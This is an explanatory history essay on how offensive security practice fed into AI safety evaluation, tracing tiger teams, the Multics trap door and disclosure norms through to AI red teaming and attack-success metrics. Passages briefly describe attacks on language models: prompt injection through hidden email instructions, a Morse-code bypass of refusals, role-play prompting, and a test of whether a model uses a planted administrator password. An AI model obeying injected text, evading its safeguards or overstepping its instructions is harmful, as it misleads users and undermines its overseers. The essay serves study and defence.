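# How offensive security talent shaped AI safety evaluation

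## Two professions and the question of influence

Offensive security is the trade of attacking computer systems, with permission or for a state, to find or use their weaknesses. Its practitioners work in intelligence agencies, military units and commercial testing firms. AI evaluation is the younger trade of testing AI models, mainly the large language models behind chatbots and software agents, for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Many evaluators work for the companies that build the models. Others work for governments, notably at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, which became CAISSI in 2026.

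In recent years people have moved from offensive security into AI evaluation, and some now hold senior posts there. A recurring route like this, from training in one kind of institution to a job in another, is a talent pipeline. It is harder to establish what these people brought with them. Evaluators share habits about what to test, what to accept as proof, whom to tell and what to leave out, which together make up an evaluation culture. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) uses "culture" in much the same way, for the people who evaluate and their norms, interests and terminology. Some of these habits closely resemble those of people who break into networks for a living. But the resemblance is weak evidence that the habits came from offensive security, and judging it requires some idea of how each profession works.

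### An authorised break-in

Suppose a building society with 400 staff wants to know whether an outsider could reach its customers' records. It hires four people from a testing firm for two weeks. The example follows the phases of planning, discovery, attack and reporting in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote for the US standards agency, NIST.

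During planning, before any attack, the two sides write down the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as "detailed guidelines and constraints" for a test. The building society also signs its permission, without which the attacks would be a crime. The website, the staff laptops and the office network are in scope. The payroll supplier's servers are out of scope, because the building society does not own them and cannot give anyone permission to attack them. The testers must leave the payment system alone during business hours, and each side gives the other a phone number that somebody will answer at night.

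The testers then collect staff names from the website and scan the society's public addresses for running services. They find an old file-transfer server whose version number matches an entry in a public database of known flaws. The match shows only that a flaw may exist, so they try to exploit it, and they get in with the privileges of a minor user account. A script on that server contains a password that also opens a backup machine, where they find a copy of the customer database. They take a screenshot of the list of tables and stop without opening any customer's record. In their report, they trace the path so that the society's staff can repeat it, and recommend a fix at each step.

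A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, within an agreed scope, that ends in a report to the owner. Scarfone and colleagues explain that scanning software checks only whether a weakness might exist, while a successful attack confirms it. Most penetration tests also look for combinations of flaws, since several minor flaws exploited in sequence can give more access than any one of them. An exploit can crash the machine it targets, and experienced testers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

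If the file-transfer flaw had been new, other customers of the same product would have been exposed too. The custom in that case is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the product's maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay.

A year later the building society might ask for a red team, a group that plays the adversary to test a plan, an organisation or a system. The red team might copy the methods of a particular extortion gang, and the managers might not warn their security staff, because the test includes whether the staff notice. According to NIST's glossary entry for *red team*, the exercise is meant to show the impact of a successful attack and what works for the defenders, the blue team. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) traces the colours to Cold War military simulations, in which red was the enemy and blue the home side.

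The testers probably learned some of their craft in capture-the-flag contests (CTFs). Each challenge hides a string of characters, the flag, which contestants submit to prove they solved it. The testers may also have practised on a cyber range, a simulated network where people can rehearse or measure attacks without harming anyone.

An operator in an intelligence agency uses many of the same techniques as a penetration tester, but under different conditions. The target has not consented, the report goes to the operator's own government, and a newly found flaw may be worth more while the vendor doesn't know about it. Both count as offensive security professionals, but there is no reason to expect them to bring the same views on disclosure to their next job.

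### What AI evaluators test

If a developer gives outside evaluators three weeks with a model it is about to release, the evaluators could spend that time on several quite different problems.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. They might put the model on a cyber range, give it hacking tools, allow it twenty attempts and have the developer switch off its refusals. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a model look safer than it is. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A model that fails may lack the skill, or the testers may have prompted it badly. Many capability evaluations test skills unrelated to computers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026),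 a developer's account of one model's risks, includes a test of practical virology on which human experts scored 22% and an openly available model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 41%.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do unprompted, including whether it oversteps its instructions. The evaluators might give the model a tedious office task, leave an administrator's password in a nearby file, and watch whether it uses the password without being told to. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows why propensities need a different mathematical model from capabilities. More capability never hurts on a task, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so a reckless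 model fails by taking the 1% chance and a timid one fails by taking the certain $10. Capability is usually modelled as a single S-shaped curve that rises with ability. For propensity, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a hill-shaped curve with success most likely inside a band of acceptable risk-taking.

Evaluators need results on both capabilities and propensities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) links dangerous capabilities to the hazard a system poses and propensities to the likelihood that harm follows, and calls the science of measuring either one "nascent".

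Safeguard testing is closer to what most people picture. Testers try to talk or trick their way past a deployed model's safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from it. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system was released.

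The last kind of work is securing the laboratory itself. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief can then use it for any purpose and remove the developer's controls, a danger CSET raised in 2023. This work is closer to the building society's problem than anything else in AI safety, and a penetration tester could start on it with little retraining.

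People use the term AI red teaming loosely for much of this work. It usually means adversarial testing of a model or product for harmful, insecure or unwanted behaviour. But CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which grew out of a workshop with academics, officials and companies, found the boundary with capability elicitation "particularly unclear". The confusion matters in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks, because "we red-teamed the model" could mean that testers measured its hacking skill with refusals turned off, or that they tried to make it swear.

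### The other professions

Security people are one of several groups, and by some counts a small one. Machine learning researchers contributed the benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing models fairly. When Burden and colleagues sorted more than 125 evaluation papers into traditions, 57% belonged to benchmarking. Only 13 papers, about a tenth, belonged to what they call "evals", in which researchers look for worst-case behaviour, rely heavily on red teaming and typically draw on security and biology. They chose the papers for variety, so the shares are rough, and a count of papers is a poor measure of influence inside a laboratory.

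Much of the interest in propensities comes from alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Biosecurity specialists write and judge tests like the virology one. Trust and safety staff come from content moderation at social media companies. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) find that AI red-teaming and content moderation have strikingly similar lists of harms, from hate speech to self-harm. Fairness researchers look for unequal treatment. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) cite work in which language models passed harsher criminal judgments on speakers of African-American English. A tester who begins by imagining an attacker could easily miss this problem, because it arose without anyone attacking the models.

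These groups do not always respect one another's credentials. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants. An AI governance expert complained that penetration testing demands training, while AI companies recruit testers with no relevant skill and treat their findings as valid. A physician worried instead that models do well on medical exam questions that do not reflect the practice of medicine, and that only doctors can see where the models would fail. Both complaints seem fair, since they concern different tests.

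Much of the AI red teaming workforce followed no particular route into the field. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in or close to AI red teaming in China, including product managers, engineers, outsourced testers and a crisis management specialist. More than half had less than a year of red teaming experience.

### People, task or customer

If an evaluation team starts writing rules of engagement before every test, the document would look the same wherever the practice came from. A former penetration tester may have introduced it, or a government department may have required it in the contract. The team may also have come up with it independently, because anyone who runs an AI agent on a network soon wants a list of machines it must not touch.

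Each explanation has some evidence behind it. In support of the one based on people, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues concluded from 22 interviews that training shapes how practitioners see the work. Those who thought in terms of reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error, treated red teaming as a search through a vast space of prompts and counted successful attacks. Two with a background in language processing treated it as detecting bad content and scored it against labelled answers. But training and outlook matched only loosely. Twenty of the 22 held the search view, while only four described their expertise as machine learning or reinforcement learning, so an idea can evidently spread well beyond the people trained in it.

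Evaluators can also develop a habit from the work itself, without borrowing it from offensive security. Burden and colleagues attribute the rise of evals largely to the risks of language models. They also warn that failing to find flaws does not show that a system is safe, and CSET makes the same point about red teaming. Penetration testers know this rule, but it applies to any search, so an evaluator could work it out without learning it from them.

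President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, defined AI red teaming and required developers of the riskiest models to share their red-teaming results with the government. CSET notes that companies selling a product may test for false or banned content, while national security bodies care more about society-wide harm. A team that depends on a national security body for money or access has a reason to test for weapons risks, regardless of its staff's backgrounds.

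Three tests help distinguish these explanations. The easiest is to check whether the practice predates the hires. If it does, the hires did not introduce it. If it came later, the evidence is weaker, because a jump in what models can do might have prompted both the hiring and the new practice.

A better test is whether evaluators without such hires work differently. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) used an earlier review to compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. The AI papers reported no pre-engagement stage, when testers and the system's owner agree on the rules. The cyber papers contained no case of a team exploiting an AI component. If the task alone produced rules of engagement, some of the 99 AI papers should mention them. This evidence is only suggestive, because research papers often leave out paperwork and a team may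 agree on rules without reporting them. Sinha and colleagues also have a stake in the comparison, since they want the two fields to merge. They argue that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it. They also present the opposing view that AI differs in kind from ordinary software and that a security framework would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change.

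The last test of influence is whether the people involved say where their practices came from. Some do, though not always approvingly. Practitioners with earlier red-team experience told Singh and colleagues that calling an exchange of prompts "red-teaming" overlooks crucial lessons from other fields. Such testimony is useful because it identifies both what transferred and what didn't, but people may overstate the importance of their own training. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence. AI developers took the term "red team" from cybersecurity, but CSET reports that experts consider coaxing a chatbot into misbehaviour more like stress-testing software than breaking into a network.

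### What the public can see

All three tests depend on facts about who worked where and when, but these are patchy, and biographies mostly cover leaders. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's website described the earlier careers of five leaders, one of whom came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. It covered more than 100 technical staff in a single line about experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs". That line doesn't show how many of them had ever carried out a penetration test, or whether those who had were given any say in how the institute runs its own tests.

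Intelligence careers are partly secret by design. A former operator may be free to name an agency but not a unit or job, so a public count of such hires is likely to be too low. A job advert asking for CTF experience shows what an employer wanted at the time, but not who applied or who, if anyone, got the job.

Asking people directly also has limits. Gillespie and colleagues point out that company testers may have signed nondisclosure agreements and may be unable to raise concerns in public without breaching them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 76 people to be interviewed, of whom 16 worked in industry, and only three of those 16 agreed. Fifteen of their 22 interviewees were doctoral students. Public accounts therefore come disproportionately from universities, although the practices most in question are those of companies and governments.

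## From state break-in teams to a profession, 1967 to 2017

The trade's first decade is easier to study than its present, because the US government has since released many of the early reports. They date from the rise of time-sharing, in which many people used one computer at once, each from a terminal that might be miles away. Large machines were so expensive in the mid-1960s that their owners wanted to share them this way, which put strangers' programs on the same machine. A defence contractor in St. Louis was using its mainframe for classified work on a fighter aircraft. It asked the Pentagon, which had no policy on the matter, whether it could sell the spare computer time to local businesses.

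On 18 April 1967, experts from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, spoke publicly about computer security, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). They spoke at a conference in Atlantic City, where Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, warned that people would deliberately try to penetrate shared military computers. That October the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, set up a task force chaired by Ware. Its members came from the NSA, the CIA, universities and industry, so intelligence officers and computer scientists worked together from the start.

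*Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) separated closed systems, whose users all held clearances and sat at guarded terminals, from open ones, which also served uncleared users over unprotected lines. Ware's task force thought that existing technology could secure a closed system but not an open one, partly because it was "virtually impossible" to verify that a large piece of software contained no errors. It therefore wanted someone other than the builders to certify each design by listing every component that security depended on, working out how each could fail, and estimating the overall probability of a leak. It also recommended that an outside group carry out some of the tests and that some break-in attempts on sensitive systems be unannounced.

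The Pentagon classified *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) as Confidential, even though it contained nothing that couldn't be found in a well-stocked technical library, according to a cover note in the Defense Science Board's original edition. The concern, according to the note, was that readers would mistake the report for official policy because government staff had helped to write it. It stayed classified until 1975. Ware wrote in 1979 that civil agencies and most of industry had generally had no access to it.

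### The tiger teams

Government agencies and their contractors soon formed groups, called tiger teams, to attack shared computers. Aerospace engineers had used the term in 1964 for specialists who searched for every possible source of failure in a spacecraft. In one common method, the testers studied a system's manuals and specifications and listed the flaws they suspected. They ranked each flaw by how likely it was to exist and how easily they could exploit it, then tried the most promising first.

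Roger Schell, an Air Force officer, served on several of these teams. In *Computer Security* (1979), he recounts that they started with an ordinary user's limited access and in every case found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On an IBM machine that held sensitive procurement records, they asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. On a General Electric system in the Pentagon, they found that the computer left a copy of its password list in memory, where any user could print it. An intelligence organisation then put substantial effort into fixing essentially the same system, but the tiger team got around the fixes and also reached classified information on other computers in the network.

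Schell wanted money for a different approach to security, so he had a reason to choose dramatic cases. But others described the same pattern. The trade newsletter EDP Analyzer, in *The Security of Managers' Information* (1979), reported the view that nearly every carefully planned penetration attempt had succeeded.

The attack with the longest influence was on Multics, a time-sharing system whose designers at MIT and elsewhere had treated security as a main goal since 1965. The Air Force had asked Honeywell, which sold Multics, to join a project to make it more secure, but Honeywell declined because it considered the system secure enough already. Schell and a younger officer, Paul Karger, then attacked Multics to show that it wasn't, as they recalled in *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002). Both had helped develop Multics at MIT and had left months earlier, but they used no privileged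 accounts to break in, and any user of the MIT machine could read the source code.

One flaw in Multics let a user change a request after the system had checked the user's permission but before it carried out the request. Multics then carried out the changed request without checking permission again. The team used their access to retrieve a university's encrypted passwords and broke the encryption. They also deleted the traces of their break-in from the audit record, which some people had proposed as a substitute for preventing break-ins.

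They then planted a trap door, a hidden set of instructions that bypasses the security checks for anyone who supplies the right password. It took up fewer than ten instructions among 100,000. They put it in Honeywell's master copy, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. Karger and Schell had made it harmless unless someone changed one more instruction. Schell wrote that the manufacturer couldn't find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked. It was discovered about a year after the report, when a security audit at General Motors turned up a strange error message.

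*Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) still rated Multics well above its rivals. It judged the system secure enough for a building where every user had at least a Secret clearance, but not for open use. Honeywell produced a new machine that corrected the reported flaws. The tiger team broke into that machine too, through a flaw the corrections had introduced.

### What a failed break-in shows

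Despite this record, several of the people closest to the tiger teams argued against using more of them. In 1972 the Air Force commissioned a study from a panel that included two NSA employees, with Schell as the programme manager. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) called the value of tiger teams "questionable" because the results depended so heavily on who was on the team. If a team got in, its report might lead to some repairs, but nobody could tell whether other flaws remained. If a team failed, the system's security was still "unknown", though the panel noted that no known team had yet failed.

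A failed attack is weak evidence that a system is sound. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system is sound and a 50% chance that it contains one serious flaw, which the team would find 30% of the time. After a failed attack, the chance that the system is sound rises to about 59%. In practice nobody knows the team's success rate, which supports Anderson's complaint about personnel. For a trap door that opens only to a secret password, the rate is close to zero, so a failed attack barely changes the odds. This is why Karger and Schell wrote in 2002 that authorised hacking was "utterly useless" against trap doors, the method they thought a professional spy would prefer. They did think it useful for finding other flaws to repair, and Karger was by then working in an IBM laboratory that did authorised hacking.

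The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was already making the same argument about ordinary software testing in 1969.

Anderson's panel wanted designers to start with a precise statement of what a secure system must do and build from there. The central component would be a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to reach any data. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to be proved correct. The last condition ruled out the operating systems of the day, which Karger and Schell considered too large and complex for anyone even to begin a proof. Engineers called the hardware and software that would implement the reference monitor a security kernel.

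A buyer of such a system would no longer have to rely on the attackers having run out of ideas. But a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to write down, and it holds only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

### Why attack prevailed

The Air Force, MIT, Honeywell and the non-profit contractor MITRE began designing a version of Multics around a security kernel. In August 1976 the Air Force ordered its computer security work to stop. Karger and Schell, who were not neutral, describe the project as successful, inexpensive and popular with users in all three services. Schell opened his 1979 article with a bitter joke about the decision. In it, a KGB officer tells his colleagues that the Americans have dropped the kernel and won't fix their computers until they have verified examples of Soviet break-ins, so the KGB must be careful not to provide any.

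Tiger teams were good at supplying that sort of evidence. Honeywell had rejected a proposal based on argument, but changed its mind after two officers broke into its product. An attack could also begin at once on a system the customer already owned, whereas a verified system required years of work and a replacement for everything that ran on the old one. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, described penetration testing as a cost-effective tool until new designs such as the security kernel arrived. It also stressed the educational value of penetration testing, which is an obvious advantage in recruiting.

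The new designs never reached most customers. Digital Equipment Corporation built a security kernel for its VAX computers but cancelled it in 1990 before selling any. Karger and Schell reported that vendors blamed customers for refusing to pay for high security, while customers said nobody had offered it. Meanwhile, the software kept growing. The core of Multics took up about 628 kilobytes in 1973, which people then considered very large. By 2002, an example set of security rules for one version of Linux was roughly estimated at more than two and a half times that size, not counting Linux itself.

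The verification programme did leave a legacy. In *B2 Security Evaluation*, Van Vleck credits research led by Schell with producing explicit models of how the government protects documents. In 1985 Multics earned one of the higher grades under the Pentagon's new security criteria, in an evaluation that included penetration testing. Attacks had also improved its design. According to the history website Multicians, one exploit prompted two MIT researchers to propose hardware that automatically checked the arguments a program passed, and Honeywell built it into its next machine. In 2009 an Australian team finally proved that seL4, a small general-purpose kernel, met its specification. The kernel had roughly 8,700 lines of code, a tiny fraction of what an ordinary computer runs.

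Industry rules later made attack testing routine. From 2004, the payment card industry required businesses that handle card data to commission regular penetration tests. A company could now buy a test to satisfy an auditor even if it had no interest in the results.

### The agencies go on the attack

The Pentagon had paid for break-ins to protect its own computers. Edward Hunt argues in *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar* (2012) that its analysts became experts in penetration through this work, and that US intelligence agencies eventually used that expertise against other countries. In an interview for William & Mary's *In Cyberwars, U.S. equal parts problem, solution*, Hunt dated the first offensive operations to the early 1980s. Defence officials were then warning reporters about teenage hackers and the Soviet Union, and few journalists asked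 what the Pentagon was doing.

Hunt's evidence varies in quality. His example from the 1980s, a CIA plot that supposedly blew up a Soviet gas pipeline, comes mainly from a former official's memoir, and others dispute that the explosion happened. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is much better documented, since US officials anonymously confirmed their government's part in it, but it came more than thirty years after the Multics attack. Hunt's evidence is also stronger for the spread of techniques than for the movement of people. The two Multics attackers spent their later careers largely in defence. Schell became deputy director of the NSA's centre for evaluating secure computers, and Karger went on to design secure systems.

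*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) dates the NSA's first red teams to the 1980s but gives little detail about them. The best-known operation came in the 1990s, when intrusions into military networks had become common. Paul Strassmann, a former Director of Defense Information, said in 1996 that hackers controlled five or six of the Pentagon's computer systems on any given day (FCW, *Hackers Storm DOD Networks*, 2016).

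In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver without warning most of the defenders. An NSA red team of about 25 people played hackers working for North Korea. They had to obey US law and could use only equipment and software that anyone could obtain. The organisers simulated attacks on power and emergency telephone networks, but the break-ins to military computers were real. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), the team needed only four days of the two weeks the organisers had allowed.

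The ban on secret tools made the result much harder to dismiss, because commanders could not object that ordinary enemies lacked the NSA's best methods. The exercise also tested whether anyone noticed the break-in and knew whom to call, which a list of software flaws could not have shown. The public learned few details for years.

### Hackers find customers

Other people learned to break into computers without an employer and often without permission. In 1982 and 1983, a group of young people in Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s, after their area code, broke into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. One of them said his only motive was the challenge. Congress responded in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which made many kinds of unauthorised access a federal crime.

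Matt Goerzen and Gabriella Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* (2022) describes how such hackers became respectable during the 1990s. In their account, the hackers did much of this themselves by publishing flaws, embarrassing software companies, cultivating journalists and adopting the language of white, grey and black hats to show employers whom they could trust. The underground therefore gave the profession both recruits and an argument that the public had a right to know about insecure products.

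Respectable experts were making a similar case for attack. In 1993 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema circulated *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It*, a paper that told system administrators to examine their own machines as an intruder would. In 1998 seven members of L0pht, a hacker group in Boston, testified under their hacker names to a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet within 30 minutes. In 2000 L0pht joined @stake, a new security consultancy with corporate clients. Former intelligence staff were also moving into consulting, so by the early 2000s people from both backgrounds were selling similar tests to the same banks and software companies.

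Contests let newcomers prove their skill without a degree, a security clearance or a record of illegal hacking. DEF CON, a hacker convention that began in Las Vegas in 1993, held its first capture-the-flag contest in 1996. In the format that later became standard for its finals, each team runs an identical set of deliberately flawed programs. It has to repair its own copies and keep them working while stealing flags from the other teams. Qualifying rounds usually consist of separate puzzles. A computer can check whether a flag is correct, so the contestant's reputation doesn't matter. Automatic checking later made these puzzles attractive as tests for AI models. However, contestants know that somebody has planted a flaw for them to find, which isn't true of most real work.

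### Selling flaws and publishing them

A hacker who found a flaw in a product by chance had no client to report it to. In 1995 Netscape offered cash for serious security flaws in a test version of its web browser, starting one of the first bug bounties. A bounty is a standing public offer that replaces a contract. The company states which products people may attack and pays for the flaws they find. Other software makers followed slowly. Google began paying for flaws in its browser in 2010. In 2016 the Pentagon invited outsiders to attack some of its public websites, and more than 1,400 people registered and submitted 138 valid reports.

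By then governments were buying flaws too, to use them. Charlie Miller, a former NSA employee, reported in 2007 that he had sold one to a US government agency for $50,000. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was then offering $500 for one. Someone who found a flaw could therefore be paid either to report it so that it could be fixed or to keep quiet while it stayed open.

The people who reported flaws for free disagreed about when to publish. Telling the vendor first was an old practice. Abbott and Webb (1976), in a report from the US National Bureau of Standards, described it as usually the most efficient way to get a flaw corrected. The bureau had sent vendors lists of specific flaws in their systems along with early drafts of the report. The CERT Coordination Center, which the Pentagon funded after a worm disrupted the internet in 1988, also worked quietly with vendors. Many hackers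 thought this let vendors ignore reports for months. On Bugtraq, a mailing list that opened in 1993, they practised full disclosure, publishing the details, often with a working exploit, so that customers could protect themselves and the vendor had to act.

Companies objected that criminals could read the list too. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy". The two sides gradually settled on deadlines. In 2000 CERT announced that it would normally publish after 45 days, whether or not a fix was ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, adopted a 90-day limit in 2014. This form of coordinated disclosure gave companies time to fix flaws and let researchers keep the right to publish.

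### The habits of the trade by 2017

Written scope came from the need to distinguish a security test from a crime. When the Air Force bought computer time from MIT and Honeywell, the contracts said it would use the time for security testing, so Karger and Schell never had to argue that their attack was legal. Randal Schwartz, a programmer working for Intel, had no such document when he ran a password-cracking program on the company's accounts. He said he was trying to improve its security, but an Oregon court convicted him in 1995. A written scope protects the tester and the system's owner, but testers don't examine anything outside it.

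Testers learned to build working exploits because system owners tended to deny that a flaw mattered, and a demonstration ends that dispute quickly. L0pht's slogan, "Making the theoretical practical", was a retort to a company that had dismissed a flaw as theoretical. The drawback of relying on demonstrations is that a harm nobody can demonstrate in a two-week test, such as a well-hidden trap door, may no longer be discussed.

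No client can afford to test every possible attack, and one way to choose which to test is to name an adversary. The Multics team had Soviet spies in mind, and the NSA's team in 1997 had North Korea in mind. In 2014 the Bank of England began a scheme, CBEST, in which testers copy the methods of groups identified in intelligence reports as threats to a particular bank. Naming an adversary keeps a test realistic and gives the defenders something specific to prepare for. It works less well against an adversary nobody has seen before, and it isn't designed to find harm that occurs without an adversary.

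The embargo protected users during repairs. Karger and Schell held back their 1974 report until the flaws behind every break-in it described had been fixed. Until then, they shared information only with people who needed it for their work, a rule known as need-to-know. They encrypted their attack programs and kept the printed copies in a safe approved for Top Secret papers, though nothing in the safe was classified. Civilians also restricted access. Saltzer (1974) sent *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, MIT's list of verified but unrepaired flaws, to 19 named people, including Schell.

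Need-to-know restrictions, unlike an embargo, can continue indefinitely. Karger and Schell had already complained in 1974 that managers of systems penetrated by tiger teams rarely let anyone publish the details. The two officers thought that this secrecy did nothing to stop a skilled attacker and delayed a proper solution. Michael Hayden, who had led both the NSA and the CIA, also complained to Fortune (2016) that secrecy had kept policy immature. He said that companies kept quiet because of liability and the government because of security.

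But intelligence agencies also withhold flaws so they can keep using them. The NSA had reportedly used one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the extortion software WannaCry used the exploit to spread around the world, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly blamed governments for stockpiling flaws. That November the White House published its rules for deciding which flaws to report to vendors. Officials from several agencies weigh the danger to users against the value to intelligence, police and military operations, and they may still keep a flaw secret.

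## Red teaming is applied to AI, 2018 to early 2025

Three months after the White House published those rules, 26 researchers urged AI developers to adopt some of the security trade's methods in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). They wanted developers to use red teams extensively to look for safety problems as well as security flaws. They also proposed research into confidential reporting of AI flaws and into formal verification. The Air Force's debates of the 1970s had also considered both attack and proof.

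"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) covers only cases in which someone uses or subverts an AI system to harm another party's security. It leaves out algorithmic bias, which had received more attention from other researchers. That was a sensible limit for one report, but anyone who learned about red teaming from it would have learned to start with an adversary.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had 26 authors, only two of whom listed a security company, Endgame, as their employer. Most of the others worked at universities, policy institutes or OpenAI, so the early case for AI red teaming came largely from outside the security industry.

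Microsoft, which already had conventional red teams, set up one for AI in the same year under Ram Shankar Siva Kumar. At first it looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and for evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. For example, a criminal might change a malicious file until a detector labels it harmless. In 2020 Microsoft and the non-profit MITRE published a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's list of the methods real intruders use against networks, and kept the same format, so in this case the habit clearly came from security.

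In 2021, Microsoft's AI red team was still working mostly on application security, according to its own account, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft later got early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and built it into Bing Chat, which it released in February 2023. Unlike a malware detector, which returns a label, a chatbot can produce almost any text for almost anyone, so the team began testing for hate speech, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm as well as data theft.

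Language models also created new openings for attackers. In an attack called prompt injection, a scammer might email someone whose AI assistant summarises their messages, and hide instructions in the email to display a malicious link. The assistant may follow them because it can't reliably distinguish the scammer's text from the user's instructions. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, far too many to test entirely by hand, so it used PyRIT, a program it had written to send many variants of an attack and score the replies.

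### Crowdworkers against a chatbot

Machine learning researchers took a different route to red teaming. In 2019 a team at Facebook paid crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a filter would miss, then retrained the filter on them. The team called this "build it, break it, fix it", a name a security contest at the University of Maryland had already used.

The best-known exercise of this kind took place at Anthropic, where Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). Nearly all came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and those workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. The instructions were to "make the AI behave badly" and be creative, and they included a few suggested topics.

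After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave each attempt two chances to produce something harmful. The researchers also used the choices to train a second model that scored replies for harmlessness, and they could then train the chatbot to earn better scores. The attacks therefore supplied data for fixing the chatbot, whereas a penetration tester gives the owner a report of what to repair.

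The workers carried out 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. Among the models trained on human preferences, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. The most resistant type generated sixteen replies and showed the worker only the two with the best harmlessness scores. It often resisted attacks by giving evasive replies.

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their crowdsourced attacks. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some saved time by reusing a template that asked for insults beginning with different letters. Although the models had been trained on computer code, the researchers saw no attempts to make them write malicious programs, which a penetration tester would probably have tried first. Anthropic's staff also found that asking the model to play a malevolent character was effective, but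 this technique was absent from the published attacks.

The two traditions overlapped. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, co-wrote both the 2018 report and the crowdworker study. Clark had been a technology journalist, and Amodei had trained as a physicist before moving into AI research. The idea of red teaming could therefore pass from security into machine learning without hackers changing jobs.

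### What counts as a successful attack

Microsoft's security staff and Anthropic's crowdworkers attacked different targets and proved success in different ways. In one Microsoft operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an application that used AI to process video. It relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component, and they uploaded a specially made file that caused the server to send requests to internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. Anyone with the file could check that the attack worked before these changes and failed after them.

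Anthropic's crowdworkers attacked only the model, through conversation, and rated their own success from 0 to 4. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined because they considered harm complex and subjective. They also asked three other people to rate a sample of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among all the raters, including the attackers, was poor, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49.

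Later researchers replaced many of the human raters with software, but this did not settle what they were measuring. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Most reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful. Only five of the 76 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

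Wan and colleagues then ran eight automatic evaluators drawn from these papers on the same set of replies from two models. For one attack method, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator and the model. A classifier called HarmBench rated the older model as more vulnerable (4.4% versus 1.9%), though that gap could be due to chance. OpenAI's moderation tool rated the newer one as more vulnerable (7.7% versus 3.5%), but it had counted dozens of refusals as successes, mostly because the model mentioned bombs while declining to help build one. A single human annotator, applying one set of rules, found little difference between the models.

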